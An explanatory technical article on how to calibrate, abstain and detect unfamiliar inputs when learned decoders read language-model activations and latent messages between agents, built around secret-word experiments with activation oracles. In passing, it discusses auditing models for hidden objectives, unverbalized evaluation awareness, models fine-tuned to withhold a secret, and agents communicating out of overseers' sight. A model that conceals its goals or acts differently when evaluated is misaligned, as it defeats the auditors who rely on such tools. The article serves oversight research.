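# Calibration, abstention and out-of-distribution detection in learned decoders of model activations and agent messages

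## What learned decoders are and what their readings claim

A learned decoder is a model trained to turn another model's internal vectors into statements people can read. Language models compute a good deal that never appears in their output, and nobody can directly read the long lists of numbers they compute with. Some decoders also read the vectors that AI agents send each other. Developers already use such readings to audit models before release, but the statements are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers study calibration to learn how likely a given reading is to be right, abstention to learn when the decoder should give none, and out-of-distribution detection to learn which inputs it cannot read.

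A decoder can state the same confidence for a right answer and a wrong one. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, so that each copy would give hints about one word but never write it. For one copy the word was "blue". They fed that copy's internal vectors to a decoder and asked it for the secret word. The decoder answered correctly in one sample and named a different word in another, and both times it rated its confidence at 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they asked the same question twenty times with some randomness, the correct answer came back in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%, so the frequency of each answer gave a sign of doubt that the stated confidence did not.

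### The kinds of reader and what they read

The *target model* is the model being inspected. At each layer, it computes a vector of thousands of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each of these vectors is an *activation*. Most work on decoders uses activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

The simplest reader is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true. A probe outputs a score, which anyone with labelled examples can check. But someone has to choose the property before training the probe, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually can't name it that early. This is a large part of the appeal of readers that output free-form text.

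An *activation oracle* is a decoder that answers questions in words about activations inserted into it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name. Its open-weight oracles are copies of the target model with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The oracle therefore keeps the underlying chat model's knowledge, which helps it phrase answers. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) points out that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge without reading anything from the activation, so a correct answer may not come from the activation.

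A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models that describes an activation in text without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts both models from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only the text and outputs an estimate of the original vector. The researchers train both models so that the estimate is close to the original.

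A *latent message* is a vector, or a set of vectors, that one agent passes to another in place of text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys systems that send embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches (the stored intermediate results that a model reuses when it attends to earlier tokens). *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system in which the sender passes on its last-layer hidden states, optionally compressed. A person supervising such agents has no transcript of the exchange, so a decoder's reading of the vectors may be the only readable version.

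### One query, step by step

In the "blue" experiment, the target first processes a short prompt, such as "Hint me". The researchers record its activations at layer 48 of 64, at the last ten token positions, and call them $h_1, \ldots, h_{10}$. They then write a separate prompt for the oracle, which is not given the target's text. This prompt has a line giving the layer number, then ten placeholder tokens, then a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

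The oracle runs this prompt through its first two layers. At that point it has its own vectors at the ten placeholder positions, $r_1, \ldots, r_{10}$, which reflect nothing but the prompt. Each of them is then changed to

$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, and $s$, normally 1, sets the strength of the insertion. The remaining layers process the altered vectors along with the question, and the oracle writes its answer token by token. Torrielli and colleagues get a stated confidence by adding a follow-up question while keeping the same vectors in place.

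This step keeps the direction of $h_k$ but discards its length. For example, suppose the oracle's own vector is $r_k = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $h_k = (0, 2)$. Dividing $h_k$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, multiplying by the length of $r_k$ gives $(0, 5)$, and adding $r_k$ gives $(3, 9)$. If $h_k$ were $(0, 2000)$, the sum would still be $(3, 9)$.

Karvonen and colleagues chose this rescaling so that one oracle could take vectors from several layers, and even differences between two models' activations, without separate tuning for each. As a result, an abnormally long activation reaches the oracle at a normal length, and a tiny difference between two models reaches it at the same length as a huge one. Any test that uses length to detect unusual inputs must therefore measure the raw activation. The same applies to NLAs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to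 length one.

The original method overwrote $r_k$ with the inserted vector, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, vectors at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. They fixed this by adding the vector to $r_k$ instead, which is why the formula has a plus sign. Other decoders insert activations differently. NLAs overwrite $r_k$, while *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from five neighbouring layers and doubles the insertion strength, with modest gains from each change. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of the target and inserts each into the matching layer of the oracle. The term "activation oracle" therefore covers a family of decoders, and a confidence score that works for one may not work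 for another. All four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested follow the Karvonen recipe, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### What the training data reward

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the idea of training a model for this job in *LatentQA*. Earlier methods inserted activations into a model that had never been trained on such inputs. LatentQA used supervised learning on triplets of activation, question and answer. To make the triplets, Pan and colleagues put an instruction (a "control"), such as to take on a certain persona, before an ordinary prompt and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a copy of the target model to give those answers from the activations alone.

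Karvonen and colleagues widened the mix to about one million examples:

- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the words just before or just after the place where the activation came from. Half of the source text is web text and half is chat conversations.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true.
- 64,000 are LatentQA questions about system prompts, for example "What is the assistant's tone?"

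Three fifths of the training rewards recovering nearby words, so an oracle can easily learn *text inversion*, which means answering from the words it recovers near an activation without reading anything further from it. To limit this, Karvonen and colleagues supplied only a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because an oracle given the whole sequence could often rebuild the text and classify that. Jakkli and colleagues still attribute many apparent successes of the released oracles to text inversion. The secret-word task avoids the problem because "blue" appears nowhere in the text, so even a perfect reconstruction would give a wrong answer.

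Another fault in the data bears more directly on confidence. Bauer and colleagues argue that the answers to many LatentQA questions can't easily be retrieved from the activations supplied. An oracle trained to answer anyway learns to guess, and may learn to make things up. They replaced LatentQA with questions written by a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), which splits a target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The question is chosen so that its answer can plausibly be retrieved from the activations of the earlier part but not from its text. This replacement gave the largest single improvement in their recipe. That is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because the new questions also differ in other ways, including the model that wrote them.

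Karvonen and colleagues say that they did not train their oracle to express uncertainty and that it often answers when its confidence is low. This leads to *confabulation*, a specific, plausible claim that the decoder's input does not support.

The activations used to train the oracle all come from the ordinary, unmodified model. Auditors then apply the oracle to fine-tuned versions of that model, because those versions contain the hidden information they are looking for. This matters for drift because the most interesting use of an oracle starts outside the range of its training data. Karvonen and colleagues show that oracles can generalize this far, at least some of the time.

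### Three things a claim can be about

A *claim* is one statement in a decoder's output that can be true or false by itself. It may concern the input text, what the activation encodes, or what the target model does with that information. Decoders mix these three kinds of claim, often within one sentence, and a poem that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave to Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a reader has to distinguish them.

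The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The description quoted phrases supposedly from the text, including one about "wearing my white jacket". This is a claim about the input text, so it can be checked by searching the prompt, which doesn't contain the phrase.

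The description also mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. Testing this as a claim about *what the activation encodes* requires an independent method of reading the same vector, such as a probe trained to detect the concept. The word "rabbit" does not occur in the prompt, but that doesn't refute the claim, because the activation may well encode more than the prompt's words. The decoder's fluency doesn't confirm the claim, because a language model that had recovered only "carrot", "grab it" and "rhyming couplet" could guess "rabbit" from them.

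The researchers mainly wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was planning to end the couplet on "rabbit", which only an intervention could test. They rewrote the description so that rabbits became mice, "habit" became "house" and carrots became cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the target's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. The researchers also recognized a weaker explanation, that adding a vector made from text full of the word "mouse" simply makes "mouse" more likely. To address it, they ran a different experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description moved the model from even numbers to odd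 ones. That result is harder to explain this way because neither word names a number.

One short description thus contained both a false quotation and a theme that seemed to matter to the model's next line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that invented details about the text are easy to catch, while invented claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify. A decoder's good record on input text shows that it can recover text, but does not establish that its claims about reasoning are accurate.

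Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses "faithfulness" only for individual claims about an activation and explicitly excludes the model's later computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does, so a good reconstruction does not show that the explanation is correct. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a concept in an activation from the oracle's ability to put that concept into words, so an oracle's failure to mention "blue" does not show that "blue" is absent.

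Suppose the NLA had attached a confidence of "80%" to its remarks about the rabbit. That could be the chance that the word is in the prompt, that a probe would find the concept at the line break, or that steering against the concept would change the rhyme. These have quite different answers in the example, so a single number can't be right about all of them. Until someone specifies which event would make the claim true or false, there is no hit rate to compare with the stated confidence.

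In the secret-word task, the event is defined exactly, since the answer either is the word the researchers trained into the model or it is not. Audits rarely have an event this well defined. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It compares the oracle's scores for the two words and averages over both orders of the question, to cancel any preference for the word that comes last. The result is a well-defined number, but no one can observe the belief. One could check whether the transcript came from an evaluation, whether the activations differ between evaluation and deployment, or whether the model behaves differently when steered towards one or the other, but each check would give the number a different meaning.

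### What a trustworthy report contains

Once the event is fixed, *calibration* means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures miscalibration. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *AUROC* is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance level. A low ECE does not imply a high AUROC. For example, a decoder that is right 23% of the time and always states 23% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the correct answers.

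*Abstention* is withholding a reading. *Coverage* has two meanings. In selective prediction, where a system answers only when its confidence is high enough, coverage is the share of inputs it answers. For a conformal set, a list of candidate answers built to include the true one at a chosen rate, coverage is the probability that the list includes the true answer. *Distribution drift* is a difference between the activations a decoder was trained or calibrated on and those it now receives. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* scores how far an input lies from a reference set and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. An *adversarial input* is one designed to make the decoder misread it or the detector fail to flag it.

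A report that a user could rely on would contain a checkable claim, a confidence that the claim would pass the check, the other readings that fit the same activation, and a judgment of whether the input was suitable for decoding. In the "blue" experiment, the oracle gave only a wrong claim and a worthless confidence. Repeated sampling would have given a better confidence, 10%, and shown the oracle's other likely answers.

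It is harder to judge whether the decoder can read a given input. Torrielli and colleagues compared layers of Qwen3.6-27B and found that the oracle identified the secret word 41% of the time from layer 48 and 6% of the time from layer 32. Guessing among the twenty candidate words would be right 5% of the time. The oracle had trained on activations from both layers, so a detector that only checked whether an activation resembled the training data might well have accepted those from layer 32, although the oracle could learn almost nothing about the secret word from them.

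## The theory of calibrated claims, alternative readings and abstention

Most of the theory of confidence comes from classification, where a model picks one label from a list. The theory also applies to decoders once someone has defined the event that makes a claim true.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model outputs an answer $\hat Y$ with confidence $\hat P$, and $Y$ is the true answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

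$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

This kind of calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single reading can neither satisfy nor violate it. It also covers only the answer the model ranks first. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes this "top-label" calibration from a stronger kind, which requires the probability of every label to be right. The difference matters when a report lists alternatives. A decoder could be well calibrated about its first choice, "leaf", while the 30% it gives the runner-up, "tree", doesn't match how often such runners-up are correct.

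No test set has enough answers at a confidence of exactly 0.8, so researchers sort the answers into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ and compare averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. Suppose a decoder gives 100 answers that fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are correct. The second has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.3, and 14 of them (35%) are correct. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

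The absolute value keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another, but errors can still cancel inside a bin. For example, a bin might hold 50 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 45 are correct, and 50 at 0.9, of which 30 are correct. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.3. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning never increases the calibration error, so a measured ECE is, sampling noise aside, a lower bound on the real miscalibration.

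The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Take all the answers with the same stated confidence $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them that are correct. Their average score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to

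$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the miscalibration, which is zero only when $p = q$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$. It is largest when half the readings in the group are correct and zero when all or none are. So a decoder gets a low Brier score only if its confidences are accurate and also sort the readings into mostly right and mostly wrong groups. ECE measures only whether the confidences are accurate.

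### Calibration without information

The constant decoder from the previous section, which always outputs its average accuracy as its confidence, benefits from this gap. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other hypothetical confidence estimators, all for a model that is right half the time. The table gives each estimator's ECE, along with the other measures, which are calculated from their definitions.

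| Estimator | Confidence if right / wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious but perfectly sorted | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Constant | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Random | anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

ECE ranks the constant estimator equal to the perfect one and puts the cautious estimator last, even though the cautious estimator's confidence separates every right answer from every wrong one. AUROC corrects this ranking but doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged. A user who sees only an AUROC knows that higher confidence is better, but not how often answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and can't use the AUROC to set a threshold.

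The last column is the measure Subramani and colleagues propose, *expected utility renormalized by the oracle* (EURO). ("Oracle" here means the perfect estimator, not an activation oracle.) The user trusts an answer when its estimated confidence is above a threshold $\tau$. Trusting a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, declining an incorrect one earns $\tau$, and the total is divided by what the perfect estimator would earn. AUC-EURO averages this over all thresholds. At $\tau = 0.5$ the cautious estimator scores 1. At $\tau = 0.9$ the cautious and constant estimators both score 0.9, because neither trusts any answer. The average can therefore differ from the utility at a particular user's threshold, which is the number that user needs.

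Good calibration can also fail to make confidences useful in real data. On a tool-calling task, Subramani and colleagues recalibrated six language models with a histogram, replacing each raw confidence with the average accuracy in its bin. This reduced the calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) to 0.02, but only by moving nearly all confidences towards the average accuracy, and AUC-EURO was 0.78. A random forest trained on the models' late-layer activations to predict whether an answer was correct had a higher calibration error, 0.07, but a better AUC-EURO, 0.87. A developer who compared only calibration error would therefore have chosen the less useful method. On a summarization task, all the methods scored about the same. These results concern whether a model's ordinary output is correct, so they support the choice of measure but don't show that the same method would work on a decoder's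 readings.

### What a wrong claim costs

Where the threshold belongs depends on costs. Suppose a wrong claim costs an auditor 10, because a team spends days chasing a hidden objective that isn't there, and abstaining costs 1, because somebody has to examine the activation by other means. A correct claim costs nothing. If the claim is correct with probability $p$, the expected cost of making it is $10(1-p)$, so making it is at least as good as abstaining when

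$$10(1-p) \le 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge 0.9.$$

With general losses $w$ for a wrong claim and $a$ for abstaining, the threshold is $1 - a/w$. This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1957 and extended in 1970. If $a = 1$ and $w$ is only 3, the threshold falls to two thirds. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that because the threshold depends on these losses, a system in which nobody can change it is badly built. The same decoder might reasonably answer at 70% confidence when an engineer wants leads to follow, and decline at 85% when the reading would go into a safety report.

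In the "blue" example, the stated confidence of 100 meets any threshold, so the rule would pass both the correct answer and the wrong one. If the rule instead used the frequencies from repeated sampling, 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one, it would withhold both at penalties of 10 and 1, losing a correct reading. At penalties of 3 and 1, it would pass only the correct answer.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If a decoder gives 0.95 confidence to claims that are correct 70% of the time, the user accepts them at an expected cost of 3 each, when abstaining would have cost 1. But the rule doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if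 the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. For one fixed decision, the only harmful errors are those that move a confidence across the threshold, and ECE gives them no special weight.

The penalties for wrong readings and for abstentions are often unknown or differ between users. *Selective prediction* then describes a decoder at every possible confidence threshold. As the threshold falls, the decoder accepts more readings, starting with the most confident. At each threshold, coverage is the share of all readings that are accepted, and risk is the share of accepted readings that are wrong. The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage.

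If ten readings are ranked from most to least confident and only the first four and the sixth are correct, the risk is zero at 40% coverage, one in six at 60%, and one half at full coverage. An estimator that gives every reading the same confidence cannot rank them, so its risk averages one half at every coverage, however low its ECE. Rejecting more readings usually lowers the risk with diminishing returns. Chow described this trade-off in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) works through it for quantum measurements.

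Drawing the curve requires labelled readings. Calibrated confidences would let us predict it without labels, because the expected number of errors among the accepted readings is the sum of $1-p$ over them. This is one practical reason to want calibration as well as a good ordering.

### Reporting the readings that compete

A single confidence score leaves out what else the activation might mean. The usual way to find out is to sample several answers to the same question and see how they differ, but counting identical strings can give the wrong result. Suppose that in twenty samples an oracle answers "leaf" five times, "a leaf" four times, "the word is leaf" twice, "tree" six times and "green" three times. The most frequent string is "tree", at 30%, even though 55% of the answers mean leaf.

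*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, compares the answers. In the version that *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes, each new answer is compared with one representative of every existing group. It joins a group if each of the two entails the other, and otherwise starts a new one. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, estimated from the model's probabilities or simply from how often the group occurs, the semantic entropy is

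$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c).$$

For groups of 55%, 30% and 15%, the entropy is 0.97 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if all twenty answers had the same meaning, and the maximum for three groups is 1.10. For someone reading a decoder's report, the groups and their shares, such as "leaf 55%, tree 30%, green 15%", are probably more useful than the entropy because they show which meanings to test next.

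The grouping step also makes mistakes. Two-way entailment is strict, and *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). This isn't clearly better, because when *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both kinds of grouping with human judgments of whether two answers belong together, both scored roughly 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

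Decoder claims are hard to group because they vary in how specific they are. "A rabbit" entails "an animal" but not the reverse, so the two land in separate groups even though both can be true. A user who sees "rabbit 50%, animal 50%" should believe "animal" with more than 50% confidence. Two NLA descriptions of several paragraphs will almost never entail each other in full, so grouping them requires first splitting them into single claims.

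How well semantic entropy works also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the sampled answers are. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of their grouping decisions at a temperature of 1.5 and found that grouping was unreliable and many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the context. At low temperatures, semantic entropy beat the alternatives.

More basically, agreement among samples shows only that the decoder is consistent. Torrielli and colleagues found that oracles often answer "secret" or "password", words taken from the question or from the target's prompt. If an oracle answered "secret" in all twenty samples, the semantic entropy would be zero even if that answer was wrong.

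Chow's rule needs a probability, so it cannot use an entropy of 0.97 directly. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use labelled data to train a small classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its inputs are existing uncertainty scores and the model's record on the most similar past questions. The classifier consistently beat the raw scores across their datasets and models. It needs questions with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective may not have.

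### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also reports alternatives, but it chooses how many to list so that the list contains the true answer at a rate fixed in advance. The *split* version sets some labelled readings aside for calibration and works like this, for 99 calibration readings and an allowed error rate of 10%:

1. For each calibration reading, compute a score that is high when the true answer looks implausible to the decoder. A simple choice is one minus the probability the decoder gave to the true answer.
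2. Sort the 99 scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. The 90th smallest score is the cut. Say it is 0.80.
3. For a new reading, score every candidate answer in the same way and list all those at or below the cut, which here means every candidate with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the new reading gives leaf 55%, tree 30% and green 15%, the output is the set {leaf, tree}.

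The proof assumes that the new reading is of the same kind as the calibration readings. The score of its true answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It ranks in the first 90 with probability 90%, and in that case the true answer is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. The formula uses $n+1$ because the new reading is counted along with the $n$ calibration readings.

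*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not depend on the model being correct. A bad decoder still meets it, but with larger sets. If the decoder gives each of twenty candidate words a probability of 5%, every score is 0.95, the cut is 0.95, and every set contains all twenty words, which makes the reading useless even though the guarantee holds.

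A user can treat a large set as an abstention, for example by discarding any set with more than three members. A set can also be empty, which happens with a cut at 0.80 when a reading spreads its probability evenly over ten words. In both cases, the decoder can't support a short list.

However, discarding sets changes the guarantee. Dropping empty sets raises the coverage of the rest, because an empty set never contains the true answer, while dropping very large sets lowers it, because they nearly always contain the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the true answer, and 30 are very large and all correct. If the user discards those 30, only 60 of the remaining 70 contain the true answer, or 86%. Developers who report 90% coverage for a decoder but show only its short lists should measure the coverage of those lists separately.

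### Why calibration must be split by word

In the proof, "of the same kind" means *exchangeable*. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines exchangeability as the condition that reordering the data points, including the new one, does not change their joint distribution. This condition is weaker than independence, but readings of model activations can easily violate it.

In the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues took 300 readings for each of twenty words, combining 100 prompts with three questions. All 300 readings of "blue" come from one fine-tuned target model, so if that model is hard to read, all 300 are likely to be inaccurate. An auditor who pools the 6,000 readings and calibrates on a random half gets a valid guarantee for further readings of the same twenty models, whose secrets are already known, but needs a guarantee for a new model.

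The damage shows up in ordinary recalibration. Torrielli and colleagues asked the Qwen3-8B oracle to write its confidence as a number, then fitted a two-parameter curve (*Platt scaling*) to convert it into a probability. When they fitted the curve on a random half of the readings and tested it on the other half, the ECE was 0.009. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was 0.219. The written number was almost the same for every reading, so the curve could learn little except the average accuracy on the words it was fitted to, and the test words were evidently harder. The random split hid this problem by testing the curve on the same words, so a nearly constant estimator had a very low ECE, for the reason given above.

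Splitting by word makes each word count as one data point, so the calibration set becomes much smaller. The 99 readings of the worked example would have to come from 99 words, each with its own fine-tuned model. At a 10% error rate, with nineteen words for calibration and a twentieth to read, the cut is the 18th smallest of the nineteen scores. With fewer than nine calibration words, the set has to include every candidate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that this happens when $\alpha < 1/(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of calibration points.

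A small calibration set also makes the achieved coverage less predictable, as *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) stresses. The 90% is an average over calibration sets, and any particular set gives somewhat more or less. For independent scores without ties, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 words and between 6 and 7 with 19.

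Other shortcuts break the guarantee too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) justifies the split method by assuming that the data used to build the predictor are independent of the calibration and test data. An auditor who tuned the sampling temperature on five words should therefore not calibrate on those five. Even with a clean split by word, the guarantee covers only new words that come from the same process as the old ones, and a hidden objective in a production model does not come from a list of common nouns. For data that are not exchangeable, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee, with coverage reduced by a slack term. Researchers have also built other conformal methods for drifting inputs.

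Even when every assumption holds, coverage is an average over inputs. Suppose a decoder's sets always contain the true word for eighteen of twenty target models and never for the other two. Its coverage is 90%, but an auditor reading one of those two models will get a wrong set every time and can't tell from the set itself that it is wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the true answer is on the candidate list. If the secret is "snow" and the list omits it, the decoder divides all its probability among the wrong words and may well return {leaf} alone. This seriously limits the theorem's use in audits, because a list of possible hidden objectives contains only those its writer thought of.

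### Two reasons to abstain

The decoders discussed so far abstain because several readings compete. A decoder may also need to abstain because the input is unlike anything it was built to read. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, illustrate the difference with an image classifier for cows and camels. A photograph of one of the animals may be too blurry to tell which it is, which the literature calls *aleatoric* uncertainty. If the classifier is instead given a sharp photograph of a screwdriver, neither label applies, and the uncertainty is called *epistemic*.

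Ambiguous activations and unfamiliar ones call for different responses from a decoder's user. If "leaf" and "tree" are both plausible readings of an ordinary activation, the user can look at the list of candidates, ask a narrower question or read another token position. If the activation comes from a model altered so heavily that its vectors no longer resemble the decoder's training data, the list itself is suspect, and the user needs another decoder or another method. The layer-32 activations of Qwen3.6-27B are ambiguous, because they were familiar to the oracle but nearly unreadable. A well-calibrated oracle would have given the twenty candidates nearly equal probabilities.

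The common way to handle both kinds is what Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call *reject-or-classify*. This method computes a score $u(x)$ for how unfamiliar the input is, such as its distance from known examples. It rejects inputs that score above a threshold, usually set so that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed it, and classifies the rest without taking $u(x)$ into account. They trace the method to Chow, which is a little misleading, because Chow's rule sets a threshold on the probability that the answer is right.

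They find three faults in the recipe. The two kinds of uncertainty never interact, so the recipe rejects a slightly unusual input even when the answer is obvious. It accepts or rejects each input with total confidence, so the combined output can't be calibrated. And the unfamiliarity score may be on a different scale from the classifier's scores, for instance growing too slowly to outweigh them on truly unfamiliar inputs.

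*Unified uncertainty calibration* (U2C) adds "unfamiliar" as a possible answer with its own probability. In a fresh set of ordinary labelled inputs, the method relabels the 5% with the highest unfamiliarity scores $u(x)$ as "unfamiliar". It then trains the combined model to predict the new labels, which fits a curve $\tau_u$ that converts $u(x)$ into a score on the classifier's own scale. A softmax exponentiates all the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that sum to one.

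For example, suppose "leaf" has a score of 4, "tree" a score of 1 and "unfamiliar" a converted score of 2, and $u(x)$ is just below the rejection threshold. Reject-or-classify does not use the third score and outputs leaf 95%, tree 5%. If $u(x)$ had been slightly higher, it would have output "unfamiliar" with 100% confidence. U2C outputs leaf 84%, tree 4%, unfamiliar 11%. With the costs used earlier, an auditor following Chow's rule would accept the 95% leaf output but decline U2C's, and could see that unfamiliarity was the main reason for declining. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) gives an explicit rule for outputs of this kind. It rejects an input as out-of-distribution if the extra class ranks first, rejects it as ambiguous if a known class ranks first but falls below the threshold, and otherwise answers.

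Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the two recipes on ImageNet photographs and several sets of foreign images, using four different unfamiliarity scores. U2C improved most results modestly. Its largest gain was on nature photographs with a nearest-neighbour score, where the error rate fell from 58.5% to 51.1%. Switching to another distance-based score, the Mahalanobis distance, cut the error rate there to 16.5% without U2C, but raised the error on ordinary test images from about 27% to 34%. The choice of score mattered far more than how it was combined with the classifier. On artistic renditions of familiar objects, U2C with the nearest-neighbour score made calibration slightly worse.

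Letting the two uncertainties interact also has a drawback, because under U2C a confident enough classification can override a high unfamiliarity score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a model can be confident in a region where it has seen little training data, and their analysis shows that the simple recipe does better on foreign inputs if enough of them fall there. Activation oracles that confabulate fluently on strange activations would fall in this region. A hard rejection rule may be safer for them, at least until someone shows that their confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs.

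U2C is calibrated without any out-of-distribution inputs, so its only examples of "unfamiliar" inputs are the 5% of in-distribution inputs with the highest unfamiliarity scores. It also can't detect unusual values of any feature that the score doesn't measure, such as an activation's length if the score is computed after the oracle's rescaling step.

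## Experiments with a known secret: which confidence scores can be trusted

The methods in the previous section need readings with known correct answers, which the secret-word task provides. Torrielli and colleagues used this task to compare five ways of assigning a confidence score to an activation oracle's answer.

The experiments used oracles for four target models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each of the twenty secret words was tested with 100 prompts and three questions, which gives every method 6,000 samples per oracle.

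A test of confidence needs many right and wrong answers. The oracles named the secret in 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the method and the model. Two other tasks from Karvonen and colleagues are less suitable, because the oracle is almost always right about gender and seldom right about invented personas. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all twenty words, so it could do no better than the 5% expected from guessing.

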